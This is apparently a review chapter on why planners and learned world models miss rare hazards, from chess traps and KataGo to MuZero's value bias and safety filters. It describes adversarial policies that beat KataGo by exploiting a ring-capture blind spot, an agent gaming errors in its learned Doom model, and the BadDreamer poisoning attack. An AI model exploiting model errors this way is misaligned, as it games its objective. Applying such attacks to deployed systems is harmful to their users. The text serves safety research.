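When a planner leaves some of the agent's own actions out of its search, this can only lower the value it expects. Leaving out an opponent's replies can only raise that value, because the planner assumes the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the agent. If the replies come from chance, the planner averages over them instead, and leaving out the bad ones raises the average. Leaving out actions therefore usually just reduces performance, although it is dangerous if the omitted action was the only safe one. Leaving out replies can make a dangerous plan look safe, and the predicted value doesn't show that any are missing.

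### Shallow traps in chess

Chess allows a clean test of planners that ignore some of the opponent's replies, because the rules are fully known and an exhaustive search can check the planner's answer. Minimax search examines every move and reply to a fixed depth, and assumes the opponent always picks the reply that is worst for the player.

Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, compared minimax with UCT, a Monte Carlo tree search that uses the UCB rule. They defined a level-$k$ trap as a position reached by a player's bad move from which the opponent can force a win within $k$ moves, counting both sides' moves. In a level-3 trap, for example, the opponent moves, the player answers and the opponent wins.

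They looked for such traps in 200 games between grandmasters and 200 partly random games, stopping each game at four points. After 47 moves, counting both sides, about 12% of the grandmaster positions had a trap of level 5 or lower within one move. In the partly random games, the figure was as high as 15%. They thought such sudden endings were unlikely or even impossible in Go, where the player with more territory wins.

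UCT could recognize level-3 traps but was likely to miss those at level 5 and above. The table shows its ratings for one board at each level, using the same search budget that minimax needed to find the trap. A correct rating for the trap move would be close to −1.

| Trap level | UCT's rating of its best move | UCT's rating of the trap move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 |
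| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 |

Averaging explains much of this. Suppose the opponent has 30 replies, of which one wins by force and the other 29 lead to an even game. A search that tries them equally rates the position at about −0.03, while minimax rates it at −1. UCT is designed to shift its effort toward the winning reply, but that reply looks strong only after the search has also found the right continuation. Averaging is appropriate when a robot might slide by chance, but it understates the danger from an opponent who will look for the winning reply.

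More computation did not reliably solve the problem. Ramanujan and colleagues started UCT inside the trap and let it examine ten times as many positions as minimax needed. Its rating for the traps at level 5 and above generally stayed above −0.15, though it found the level-7 trap in some runs. In the level-5 trap, UCT spent nearly 70% of its time following promising lines to positions deeper than the forced win, which was only a few moves away.

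In *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2010), Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman also counted "soft traps", in which a wrong move gives the opponent a large advantage but not a forced win. They found at least one soft trap in 52% of 50 grandmaster games. UCT played much better with a good chess evaluation function in place of random playouts, but with 50,000 iterations it was still only about as strong as a minimax search two moves deep.

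*Trade-Offs in Sampling-Based Adversarial Planning* demonstrated a hybrid of the two methods in Mancala, a board game that both play well. The hybrid uses UCT's better decisions in regions where few lines of play end the game.

Tree search guided by a trained neural network later reached superhuman strength in chess, so traps do not rule out strong play. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026), however, compared AlphaZero, a program of this kind, with exact solutions to two simpler games, Connect Four and Chomp. AlphaZero learned to play both well but did not consistently choose the moves that the exact solutions required.

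### When more search gives worse decisions

Nguyen and Ramanujan (2024), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, found that a planner can make worse decisions when it searches for longer, so more search may not fix a planner that misses dangers. They generated artificial two-player games in which every position is a win for one side, and varied the "critical rate", the chance that a move other than the designated best one turns a won position into a lost one. At a rate of 1, only one move in each winning position keeps the win.

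Suppose every position has two moves and the critical rate is 1. One of the player's moves keeps the win and the other loses it. The table shows the positions that follow each move.

| Further moves played | Winning positions after the good move | Winning positions after the bad move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 5 | 69% | 66% |

The difference halves with each move. A search that spreads its effort evenly and averages the results therefore has more trouble telling the moves apart the deeper it goes, even if it evaluates every position perfectly. A very short search would have chosen correctly.

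Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that this happens at a critical rate of 1 if the exploration constant is at least $\sqrt{N^3/(2\ln N)}$, where $N$ is the number of positions searched. For 100 positions, this minimum is about 330, far above the usual $\sqrt{2}$, but in their experiments the effect appeared with much smaller constants. They ran 500 games for each combination of settings, with up to 100,000 search iterations. At a critical rate of 1, more search led to worse decisions under every setting they tried. At 0.9 the effect depended on the other settings, and at 0.5 it almost disappeared.

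Minimax had the same problem in these games when the critical rate was high. The researchers estimated that 40% to 50% of the chess positions they sampled had critical rates above 0.9, but they did not show that more search makes a planner worse at chess. They recommend plotting the quality of a planner's decisions against its search budget before using it in a new domain. Safety engineers could use this easy test to find planners that do worse on faster computers.

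### AlphaGo's fourth game

The best-known loss by a selective planner is AlphaGo's single loss to the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, in a match it won four games to one. AlphaGo, a Go program built by DeepMind, used tree search guided by a neural network that assigned each possible move a probability, and it did little searching of low-probability moves.

In the fourth game, Lee's 78th move wedged a stone between two of AlphaGo's. DeepMind said the program had put the chance of a human playing it at about one in 10,000. If the search had divided its effort by these probabilities alone, it would have spent about 100 of every million simulated games on that move. An article in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), says the move was outside AlphaGo's calculations. The program then made a series of basic mistakes and resigned.

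This is consistent with a dropped reply, because the network estimated how likely the move was, not how much damage it would do. But AlphaGo might instead have searched the move and misevaluated the position that followed, and one game is not enough to tell which happened.

### Weak players that beat superhuman Go programs

Later experiments tested Go programs over hundreds of games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker could query KataGo's network without limit. Training it took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker played so badly in general that human amateurs could beat it.

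In Go, a player captures stones by surrounding them. The website *Adversarial policies in Go* explains that the attacker first forms a small group of stones for KataGo to surround, then surrounds the ring of stones KataGo has made. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but does not take them. For most of a typical game, it predicts with more than 99% confidence that it will win, often until one move before the attacker captures the ring.

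KataGo had a complete model of the rules, so its search could in principle have reached the capture. But the neural network that guides the search and scores positions misjudged these rings. The attack exploits both a mistaken score and a neglected branch. A planner is likely to have both faults together, because a score that makes a position look safe gives the search little reason to examine it.

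Wang and colleagues measured how much extra search helped KataGo against the attacker. With 4,096 simulated lines per move, enough for superhuman play, KataGo lost 97% of games. With a million it lost 82%, and with ten million it lost 72%, although the last two figures come from only 50 games each. Ten million lines take more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware.

People could use the attack too. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The researcher also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that head start would almost never lose to anyone.

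KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of training games from positions with such rings. This stopped the original attacker, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of games. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defences more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first was the developer's defence, after much more training. For the second, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo against it for nine rounds. The third used a vision transformer as KataGo's network, in case the old architecture had caused the problem. They then trained new opponents to attack each defended program.

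| Defence | Attacker | Lines searched per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, late 2023 | Non-ring attack | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 | New ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Final attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
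| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

Training protected KataGo well against attacks it had already faced. In the nine-round experiment, the final version lost only a few percent of games to earlier attackers. But attackers could defeat it again by slightly changing the shape of the ring, which makes little difference to a human defender. Tseng and colleagues suggest that the likely cause is training by self-play, in which a program faces only opponents that play as it does. If so, the blind spot comes from missing experience, and more search can reduce it but not remove it.

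In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in a series, as 台灣大紀元 reported in *圍棋第一人 申真諝2：1擊退AI* (2026). He apparently didn't use this attack. He had a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. According to 羊城晚报, in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin won the second game by settling large areas of the board early, which left KataGo less room to catch up. This is good strategy in a handicap game and doesn't reveal a particular blind spot.

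The following month Ke Jie, a former world champion who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, said in a livestream that people could now beat the strongest Go programs by deliberately playing foolishly, even after giving the programs nine handicap stones. 凤凰网 reported the remarks in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). Ke's account closely matches the earlier experiments, but it is a player's description, not a new test.

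### When the planner chooses its own luck

In the Go experiments, the search neglected some replies. Another design error lets the search pick whichever reply scores best for the planner. This can happen when one model generates actions and outcomes together.

The standard example is the Trajectory Transformer, introduced by Janner and colleagues in 2021. It treats a record of an agent's behavior as a single sequence of states, actions and rewards, much as a language model treats text. It plans by generating many continuations of the sequence and using beam search to keep those with the highest predicted return. The search does not distinguish continuations that score well because the action was good from those that score well because the world happened to respond well.

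Villaflor, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a choice between two actions. The first leads to a reward of 10 or −10 with equal probability, and the second to 6 or 4. The best action depends on what the planner does with the outcomes:

| Rule for outcomes | First action | Second action | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
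| Take the best, as joint beam search does | 10 | 6 | First |
| Take the average | 0 | 5 | Second |
| Take the worst | −10 | 4 | Second |

The planner chooses wrongly even when the model is perfectly accurate and the beam is wide enough to hold all four sequences. In all-outcomes determinization, an engineer introduces the same fault by turning each outcome into a separate action. Here the fault comes from applying a search method designed for text, where the program does choose every word.

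### Optimism in simulated driving

Villaflor and colleagues tested the effect with a simulated car that follows another for ten seconds. Half the time the leading car brakes hard at the last possible moment, and otherwise it speeds up. The following car cannot tell in advance which will happen. It earns reward for distance and loses 100 if it crashes. The training data came from controllers of varying aggressiveness, some of which crashed.

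The experiments also included Decision Transformer, which does no search. An engineer gives it a target return, and it picks the action that most often appeared with that return in the data. The repaired planner in the table has separate models for actions and outcomes and judges each course of action by its worst predicted outcome. The figures are averages over three training runs, with 100 trials each.

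| Method | Average return | Successful trials |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Transformer, default search | 58.8 | 100% |
| Trajectory Transformer, more aggressive search | 67.3 | 91.7% |
| Decision Transformer, highest return in the data as target | 28.5 | 50% |
| Decision Transformer, best controller's average as target | 68.9 | 100% |
| Repaired planner | 78.5 | 100% |
| Best controller in the data | 78.6 | 100% |

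With the highest target, Decision Transformer crashed every time the leading car braked. The Trajectory Transformer was safe with its default settings, which filtered out unlikely continuations and kept it close to average behavior in the data. When the researchers relaxed that filter, the model crashed in about one in six trials with braking, but its average return rose from 58.8 to 67.3. An engineer who tuned the search for return would therefore have chosen the looser filter, despite the crashes.

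The researchers then used CARLA, a more detailed driving simulator, with 25 routes through dense traffic in a town absent from the training data. The Trajectory Transformer, which searches for better plans, completed 89% of runs successfully, less than the 95.3% for a program that simply imitated the recorded driving. The repaired planner completed 96.3%, and a method that learns cautious value estimates and does no planning did best, at 99%.

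Results on a harder set of CARLA routes are less clear. The Trajectory Transformer had 3.2 collisions per kilometer and the repaired planner had 1.9, but the imitator, which has no search to make it optimistic, had 4.6. Decision Transformer with the highest target had 1.7, though its rate varied greatly between training runs. Optimism can explain the crashes in the simple test, where the researchers controlled everything else, but it was clearly not the only cause of collisions on these routes.

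### Why more data does not help

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, explain why a program like Decision Transformer keeps this fault however much data it has. If the data came from a policy that takes action $a$ with probability $\pi(a)$, then the program, given a target return $R$, chooses $a$ with probability

$$P(a\mid R)=\frac{\pi(a)\,P(R\mid a)}{\sum_b \pi(b)\,P(R\mid b)}$$

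In their example, one action always returns 1. A second returns 1 half the time but averages −2.5 because of large losses the rest of the time. A third never returns exactly 1. If the data came from random choices and the target is 1, the formula gives the first action a probability of two thirds and the second one third. The average return is then $\tfrac{2}{3}\times 1+\tfrac{1}{3}\times(-2.5)\approx -0.17$, although the program could get 1 every time by choosing the first action. More data only makes its estimate of one third more precise.

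They tested this on a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, in which new tiles appear at random. The program did no better with all five million steps of data than with 5% of them. They also proved that such a program reliably reaches a target only if the target carries no information about how the environment will respond. A return usually carries such information, because high returns partly reflect good luck.

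The fix trains the program on the average return of a group of similar runs instead of each run's own return. A neural network sorts the recorded runs into groups, and its training penalizes any grouping that helps predict the environment's random responses, so lucky and unlucky runs of the same behavior tend to fall into the same group. This raised the success rate in the game 2048 from 57% to 81%. The method needs a reasonably good model of the environment, and its results can vary with training settings. The averages also come only from recorded runs, so they can't reflect a disaster that never occurred in them.

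### Searching over actions but not outcomes

Villaflor and colleagues' planner uses one model to generate up to 16 courses of action and another to generate up to 16 ways the surroundings might respond. It simulates every pair, up to 256 in total, and follows the course of action whose worst simulated outcome is best. Each response, such as an oncoming car turning across the road, stays the same general type for the whole plan, so computation grows only in proportion to the number of steps the planner looks ahead. If the planner allowed 16 new responses at every step, ten steps would produce about a trillion futures for each course of action.

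The planner may miss a rare hazard because it considers only 16 responses. Even when the hazard is included, a worst-case rule can lead to a bad choice. The pavement robot from the first example can slide at either speed. Its worst case is $1+50=51$ at high speed and $2+50=52$ at low speed, so a planner that minimizes the worst case goes fast. Averaging over the possible outcomes gives 6 and 3, which correctly favors low speed. The worst-case rule works well in the car-following test because a car that keeps its distance can avoid the crash. When no action removes the danger, the planner needs to know how likely harm is under each action.

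Newer planners separate actions from outcomes in other ways. *Cost-Aware Diffusion Active Search* (2026) uses a diffusion model, a generative model best known for producing images, to plan for agents that search an area for hidden objects. When the model generated states and actions together, its plans were too optimistic and did not balance exploring new places against using what the agent already knew. The paper's version generates only the actions, based on the agent's current beliefs, and trains a second model to estimate their return.

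*Model-Based Online Decision Making via Generative Trajectory Planning* (2026) keeps beam search but applies it to sequences of actions. It runs each sequence through several separately learned models of the environment, so the search cannot select a favorable outcome. Using several models can reveal uncertainty about what usually happens, but if each predicts only the most likely next state, they can all miss the same unlikely hazard.

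Beam search also favors plans with overestimated scores, and separating actions from outcomes does not prevent this. *Supervised Optimism Correction* (2025) describes the problem in language models, where beam search amplifies inflated scores, particularly in situations the training data covered poorly.

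## Experiments with world models learned from data

In most experiments so far, someone had written the full model, so the researchers could list the outcomes a planner left out. No such list exists for a model learned from data. A learned model can lack a hazard because its designer chose a form that cannot represent it, or because the data contained no examples of it, and these two faults need different fixes.

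### How a program learns to predict

Learned world models are trained on records of an agent's observations, actions and rewards. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines the learned model as a system that estimates how likely each possible next state, observation and reward is, given the current state and the agent's action. The state is usually a latent state, a compressed summary of what the agent has observed so far. Training adjusts a neural network's parameters until its predictions match the recorded results as closely as possible.

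An agent can plan with a learned world model or use it to train a separate policy network, which learns by trial and error from the model's predictions, as in the Dreamer family of programs. A policy trained this way may never use the model once it controls a real machine, but Wang and colleagues warn in their review of world-model safety that the policy can retain the model's biases. Correcting the model afterward does not help until someone retrains the policy.

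### Simplified by design, or missing from the data

Many designers make the model deterministic, so that it predicts a single next state for each action. If they train it on squared error, the best prediction is the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a pedestrian in the middle of a lane will step one meter to the left or one meter to the right, with equal probability. Predicting "left" gives a squared error of 0 half the time and 4 the other half, for an average of 2. Predicting that the pedestrian stays in the middle always gives a squared error of 1, so the model learns to predict the middle, where the pedestrian will not be. A car that steers around the middle heads for one of the two places where the pedestrian might go.

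Compression can lose small but important objects. Guei, Ju and colleagues (*Demystifying MuZero Planning*, 2024) trained a network to redraw the screen from the latent states of MuZero, a game-playing program. In Breakout the redrawn screen lacked the ball, and in Ms. Pacman the ghosts were blurred. MuZero still played Ms. Pacman well, so its latent states may have contained information about the ghosts that the redrawing network could not extract.

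Designers also keep imagined futures short because each prediction builds on the last, so errors accumulate. In *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) tested a planner that looked three steps ahead and counted only the safety costs it predicted within those steps. The planner could detect danger too late when costs were sparse. Allowing one unit of cost per three-step plan would let about 70 units accumulate over a 200-step episode, but much stricter limits greatly reduced the reward.

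Designers can also save capacity by training a model to represent only what matters for reward, but the model may then omit hazards that never affected the recorded reward. Training it to reconstruct its full observations isn't necessarily safer. When Latyshev and colleagues added this reconstruction to their model's training, safety did not improve and reward fell. Their model was already learning to predict safety costs, which gave it a training signal for tracking hazards.

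Missing data cause a different problem. If an event has a probability of 1 in 100,000 per step, then 100,000 recorded steps contain no example of it with probability

$$(1-0.00001)^{100{,}000}\approx 0.37$$

A million steps would almost certainly include one such event, but only if the recorded agent did the things that can cause it. Even then, one example among 100,000 contributes very little to the average error, so a model can fit the data well without capturing it. A larger network or a probabilistic model can recover the pedestrian's missing left and right movements because both are in the data, but neither can add an event that the data do not contain.

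### MuZero's single predicted future

MuZero, which DeepMind developed as a successor to AlphaZero, is the best-studied planner with a deterministic learned model. It reached superhuman strength in Go, chess and shogi without a simulator programmed with the rules. One network turns the current observation into a latent state. A second takes a latent state and an action and returns a single next latent state and a reward. A third estimates a state's value and which actions are promising. Monte Carlo tree search combines all three.

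MuZero trains its networks by running its model on a recorded sequence of actions, typically for five steps. At each step, it compares the predicted reward, value and choice of action with targets from the record and from its own searches. This training does not require a latent state to resemble what the agent would see next.

This makes MuZero's model quite different from the determinizations in the earlier benchmarks. For the pavement robot at high speed, a determinization keeps either the safe outcome, with no further cost, or the slide, which costs 50. A latent model can predict an imaginary state with a cost of 5, the correct average, even though no real state has that cost. *λ-models* (Voelcker, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2023) proves that such a deterministic model exists under certain continuity conditions, but not that training will find it.

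An average is enough to choose the right speed in this example, but it leaves out the spread of outcomes. A guaranteed penalty of 5 and a 10% chance of a penalty of 50 can lead to the same imaginary state, so a planner cannot use the model to limit the penalty in the worst tenth of outcomes. The robot also cannot use that state to decide what to do once it is in the street.

### Why MuZero's values are biased when chance matters

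Voelcker and colleagues also prove that MuZero's method of learning values is biased in random environments, even if the model is a perfect probabilistic one. From a given state and action, let the model draw a possible next state $\hat x'$, while the real environment produces $x'$ with the same probabilities. Training compares the estimated value $\hat V(\hat x')$ with a target $y$ calculated from what really happened after $x'$. The two draws are independent, so the average squared error splits into three parts:

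$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat V(\hat x')-y)^2\big]=\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat V(\hat x')]-\mathbb{E}[y]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}\big(\hat V(\hat x')\big)+\mathrm{Var}(y)$$

The first part of the error is zero if the average value is right, and training cannot change the last part. The middle part penalizes the network for giving different values to different outcomes of the same action. Correct values differ between good and bad outcomes, so they do not minimize the error. Training therefore pulls the value of a disaster toward the values of the harmless outcomes the same action could have had.

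In the pavement example, suppose half the data come from each speed and the model predicts slides with exactly the right probabilities. The error is lowest when the network assigns a further cost of about 4.3 to being in the street and about 2.9 to being on the pavement, where the true costs are 50 and 0. The total cost is then about 4.1 for high speed and 4.9 for low speed, while the true totals are 6 and 3. The planner therefore goes fast, because the network's estimates leave out most of the cost of a slide.

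The real bias would probably be smaller, because MuZero also trains its value network directly on real observations. The bias also depends on how much the value varies between possible outcomes, so it may be small in an environment with only minor randomness, but it is larger when a rare outcome is disastrous.

Voelcker and colleagues tested the effect on a simulated humanoid learning to run, with random noise added to its actions. Their version of MuZero kept its performance at low noise, but at the highest noise level it did no better than a baseline that did not use values to train its model. IterVAML, a related method that takes its value targets from the model's own predictions and so avoids the bias, also got worse with noise, but its performance fell less. Voelcker and colleagues note that almost all common benchmarks for this kind of learning are deterministic, so they cannot reveal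 the fault.

### Adding chance to the search

*Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (Antonoglou et al., 2022) introduced Stochastic MuZero, which splits each step in two. The agent's action first leads to an "afterstate", the situation before chance intervenes, and the model then predicts the probabilities of a limited set of chance outcomes. In the game 2048, for example, the afterstate is the board after the player's move and before the new tile appears. The tree search chooses among actions but samples the chance outcomes, so it cannot select the favorable ones.

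Stochastic MuZero matched or exceeded the best earlier results in 2048 and backgammon, and it kept MuZero's superhuman strength in Go. The first two games are good tests of ordinary randomness, because new tiles or dice rolls occur on every turn and are therefore very common in the data. They are much less useful for testing how a model handles an accident that happens once in 100,000 steps. Voelcker and colleagues point out that Stochastic MuZero repaired the planning procedure but did not address the bias in how MuZero learns values.

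### Why MuZero often copes with a poor model

MuZero plays very well even though its model is often wrong. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) reports on 30 agents trained on each of two simple control tasks and 20 trained on Breakout, none of which involved randomness. The models predicted rewards almost perfectly one or two steps ahead, but were less accurate further ahead and for sequences of actions that the agent rarely took. The inaccuracy on rare sequences is a problem because planning is meant to find something better than what the agent already does.

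He et al. then changed the search so that it no longer favored the policy network's suggested actions, and replaced the learned value estimates with random playouts in the model. This search worked with a perfect model, but with MuZero's learned model it worked only partly in Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout.

In normal operation, the policy network steers the search toward familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. In Cart Pole, He et al. confirmed that this reduced prediction errors along the paths the search explored. A similar bias may have kept AlphaGo from examining Lee Sedol's 78th move, so favoring familiar actions can protect a planner from errors in its model but also make it miss an unusual danger. This bias also limits what planning can achieve. In Breakout, planning with the learned model and random playouts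 did not beat the policy network alone.

Averaging helps too. Guei and colleagues found that errors in predicted values grew as MuZero looked further ahead in Go, but that the average over many predicted states was much more accurate. Some estimates were too high and others too low, so they partly canceled. If $\mu$ is an action's true value and $\delta_i$ is the error in the $i$th prediction, the search uses

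$$\bar X=\mu+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i$$

and the second term shrinks if the errors average out to zero. In Pong the average was no better than a single prediction, but the errors stayed within a limited range.

More search improved play in Go and Gomoku and made no difference in Pong, where the agent already played almost perfectly. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell once the agent simulated thousands of futures per move, possibly because errors accumulated in the larger search tree.

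This evidence shows that planning can correct scattered errors. But leaving out a hazard makes every prediction that should have included it too optimistic, so averaging even a thousand of them gives a stable estimate that is still too optimistic.

### How cautious behavior can hide a danger

A model can learn to treat a hazardous action as safe even when its training data contains the hazard. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which an agent that visits a forest meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear with equal probability. Hugging the teddy bear gives a reward of 1, hugging the grizzly gives −0.5, and running away gives 0. The agent can instead stay at home for a reward of 0.6.

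The model predicts reward from the sequence of actions alone, without representing which bear the agent met. Suppose the agent that generated the data could tell the bears apart, and it hugged every teddy and ran from every grizzly. The plan "visit the forest, then hug" would always earn 1 in the data, so the model would learn to predict a reward of 1 for it.

| Plan | Predicted reward | True average reward |
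|---|---|---|
| Visit the forest and hug | 1 | 0.25 |
| Visit the forest and run | 0 | 0 |
| Visit, look at the bear, then decide | not in the model | 0.5 |
| Stay at home | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The planner goes to the forest, although it would do better at home even if it then chose correctly between hugging and running. The formula shows why. If $\pi$ is the recorded agent's policy, the model implicitly learns

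$$P(\text{teddy}\mid\text{hug})=\frac{0.5\,\pi(\text{hug}\mid\text{teddy})}{0.5\,\pi(\text{hug}\mid\text{teddy})+0.5\,\pi(\text{hug}\mid\text{grizzly})}$$

If the recorded agent never hugged a grizzly, the model learns that a hugged bear is a teddy with probability 1. A planner that decides to hug before meeting the bear needs the probability of meeting a teddy, which is 0.5. More records from the same agent would only reinforce the wrong estimate. Similarly, a medical model could learn that leaving the hospital makes patients healthier, because doctors send healthy patients home.

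Rezende and colleagues name MuZero as a notable example of a model that omits part of what the agent observes. One remedy is collecting data from an agent that acts without looking at the bear, but this would take an enormous amount of data in a complicated environment. Rezende and colleagues instead add a variable to the model, and everything the agent observed must pass through this variable before it affects the action. The model can then separate the effect of the action from the reasons for taking it.

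The example matters for safety because engineers often prefer to train on careful behavior. If human drivers accelerate through a junction only after checking that it is clear, a model that cannot represent what they checked may learn that accelerating through junctions is safe. Wang and colleagues describe a related risk. If a safety system replaces a policy's dangerous action with a safe one, but the log pairs the dangerous action with the safe result, the next model learns that the dangerous action was harmless.

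An attacker can create a similar gap on purpose. The review also describes an attack called BadDreamer, in which researchers inserted a rider into training videos but left the rider out of the footage that followed. The model learned to drop a visible rider from its predictions.

### An agent that cheated inside its own model

Model exploitation is the practical form of the optimizer's curse, in which the option that looks best tends to be one whose value is overestimated. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber demonstrated model exploitation in 2018 with an agent that had to survive in a simple version of the video game *Doom* by dodging monsters' fireballs. They recorded random play, used it to train a model to predict how the game would continue, and then trained the agent entirely inside the model.

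In some of these imagined games, the agent found ways to move that stopped the monsters from shooting at all. When a fireball began to form, the agent could move so that it disappeared. These tricks relied on errors in the model and did not work in the real game.

Ha and Schmidhuber controlled the randomness of the imagined games with a setting called temperature. At a low temperature, the model nearly always continued with its most likely prediction, much like a determinization. At a high temperature, unlikely continuations appeared more often. The scores are the average number of time steps the agent survived.

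| Temperature | Score inside the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The agent trained at the lowest temperature scored nearly perfectly inside the model but did slightly worse in the real game than a random policy, which scored 210. At low temperatures the monsters hardly ever shot, because the model rarely moved from a quiet scene to one with a fireball. The extra randomness at higher temperatures restored the fireballs and made the tricks unreliable, so the agent had to learn to dodge.

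Too much randomness made the imagined game so hard that the agent learned less. The best temperature was slightly above 1, which made the model a little more random than the data supported. The method worked because fireballs were common in the recorded games. Raising the temperature makes unlikely predictions more frequent, but it helps little with events the model has never learned to predict.

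### Ensembles and pessimism

A more targeted defense estimates where the model is unreliable and keeps the planner away from those places. Engineers often train several models, called an ensemble, and treat disagreement between them as a warning. MOPO, one of the methods in the October 2026 review, subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

where $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, $u$ is the estimated uncertainty and $\lambda$ sets the degree of caution. MOReL, a similar method, treats unfamiliar regions as traps with a very low reward. Both can stop a planner from choosing an action merely because the model has little data about it.

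A penalty for disagreement between models can fail when the same event is missing from all their training data. Suppose engineers train five models, each on 100,000 steps drawn at random, with repetition, from the same 100,000 recorded steps. If the record contains one example of an accident, each model has a 37% chance of missing it, but the chance that all five miss it is only 0.7%. An accident that occurs on average once per 100,000 steps also has a 37% chance of never appearing in the record, in which case all five models miss it. They may then agree perfectly, which makes the penalty zero.

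Disagreement between the models is therefore more likely to warn of a hazard when the action is new. Their predictions will often vary widely for an action that nobody has tried, but they may agree when a familiar action has a rare bad outcome, because they have all learned its usual result from thousands of examples.

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained an ensemble of world models on 1,500 runs of a small simulated car, then added a slippery region where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The ensemble's predictions there were wrong, but its members disagreed about as much inside the region as outside it, and their disagreement stayed below the alarm threshold until the car hit an obstacle.

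Uncertainty estimates that are good on average do not solve this, because they may not hold for the plans the planner selects, as Wang and colleagues note. They also report that COMBO, a later method in the same line of work, avoided explicit uncertainty estimates because these were sometimes too unreliable to guide learning.

How a planner combines predictions also matters. Latyshev and colleagues compared three rules for combining several estimates of future safety cost when training their agent. Taking the lowest estimate led to dangerous violations, and taking the highest made the agent too cautious to perform well. They chose the average because it gave the best balance. However, averaging offers no special protection against a cost that every estimate leaves out.

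### Switching between a plan and a learned policy

SPOWL, the complete system that Latyshev and colleagues built, has a planner and a separately trained cautious policy. The planner looks for short sequences of actions that the model predicts will earn at least as much reward as the policy's suggestions, at no greater safety cost. Before acting, the agent compares the first step of the plan with the policy's action, using learned estimates of long-term reward and cost. It takes the planned step only if that step is at least as good on both estimates.

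SPOWL adjusts the planner's safety limit according to the policy's own estimated cost, which avoids having to choose a fixed limit. Early in training, the policy was still unsafe and its cost estimates were high, so a strict fixed limit stopped the agent from exploring. A looser one led to many more violations.

The researchers tested it in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks in which robots must reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. The table compares it with TD-MPC2, a similar planner that ignores safety, and SafeDreamer, an earlier safe planner. Each cell shows the average reward followed by the average safety cost per episode, after five million steps of training.

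| Task | SPOWL | TD-MPC2 | SafeDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, easier goal task | 26.9 / 1.5 | 27.5 / 52.3 | 12.0 / 10.3 |
| Point robot, harder goal task | 13.7 / 4.8 | 27.4 / 179.0 | 5.2 / 0 |
| Point robot, buttons | 10.0 / 5.4 | 33.4 / 103.3 | 0.1 / 0.3 |
| Car, easier goal task | 31.3 / 1.0 | 34.8 / 51.2 | 6.6 / 0 |
| Four-legged robot, easier goal task | 19.0 / 0.3 | 27.9 / 72.6 | 1.1 / 0 |

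SPOWL removed most of the safety cost and often kept much of the reward. SafeDreamer's safety cost was even lower in several tasks, but partly because its robots achieved very little. The planner chose more than 60% of SPOWL's actions, and switching between the planner and the policy worked better than using either alone.

The low final costs don't include the costs incurred during training. In the easier task with the point robot, SPOWL's cost averaged 0.0133 per step over all five million steps, for a total of about 66,500, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a street. The hazards were also common, since the planner that ignored safety had a cost of 50 or more in every task in the table. If a hazard were missing from the training data, neither the policy nor the planner would have learned about it, and the estimates used to choose between them would miss it too.

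### A safety filter that responds to prediction errors

A safety filter checks each action just before a robot takes it and substitutes a safer one if necessary. Some filters use a learned value $V(z)$, which estimates how far from failure the robot can stay if it starts in latent state $z$ and acts as safely as possible. The filter intervenes when this value falls too low. But if engineers train $V$ inside a world model, $V$ inherits the model's mistakes.

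Cao and Bansal's filter compares each prediction with what the robot then observes. If $\hat z_t$ is the predicted latent state and $z_t$ is the one inferred from the new observation, the error is $e_t=\lVert z_t-\hat z_t\rVert$. The filter uses recent errors to set a radius $\rho$ around its next prediction, then assumes the worst state within that radius:

$$\bar V(\hat z_{t+1})=\min_{\lVert z-\hat z_{t+1}\rVert\le\rho}V(z)$$

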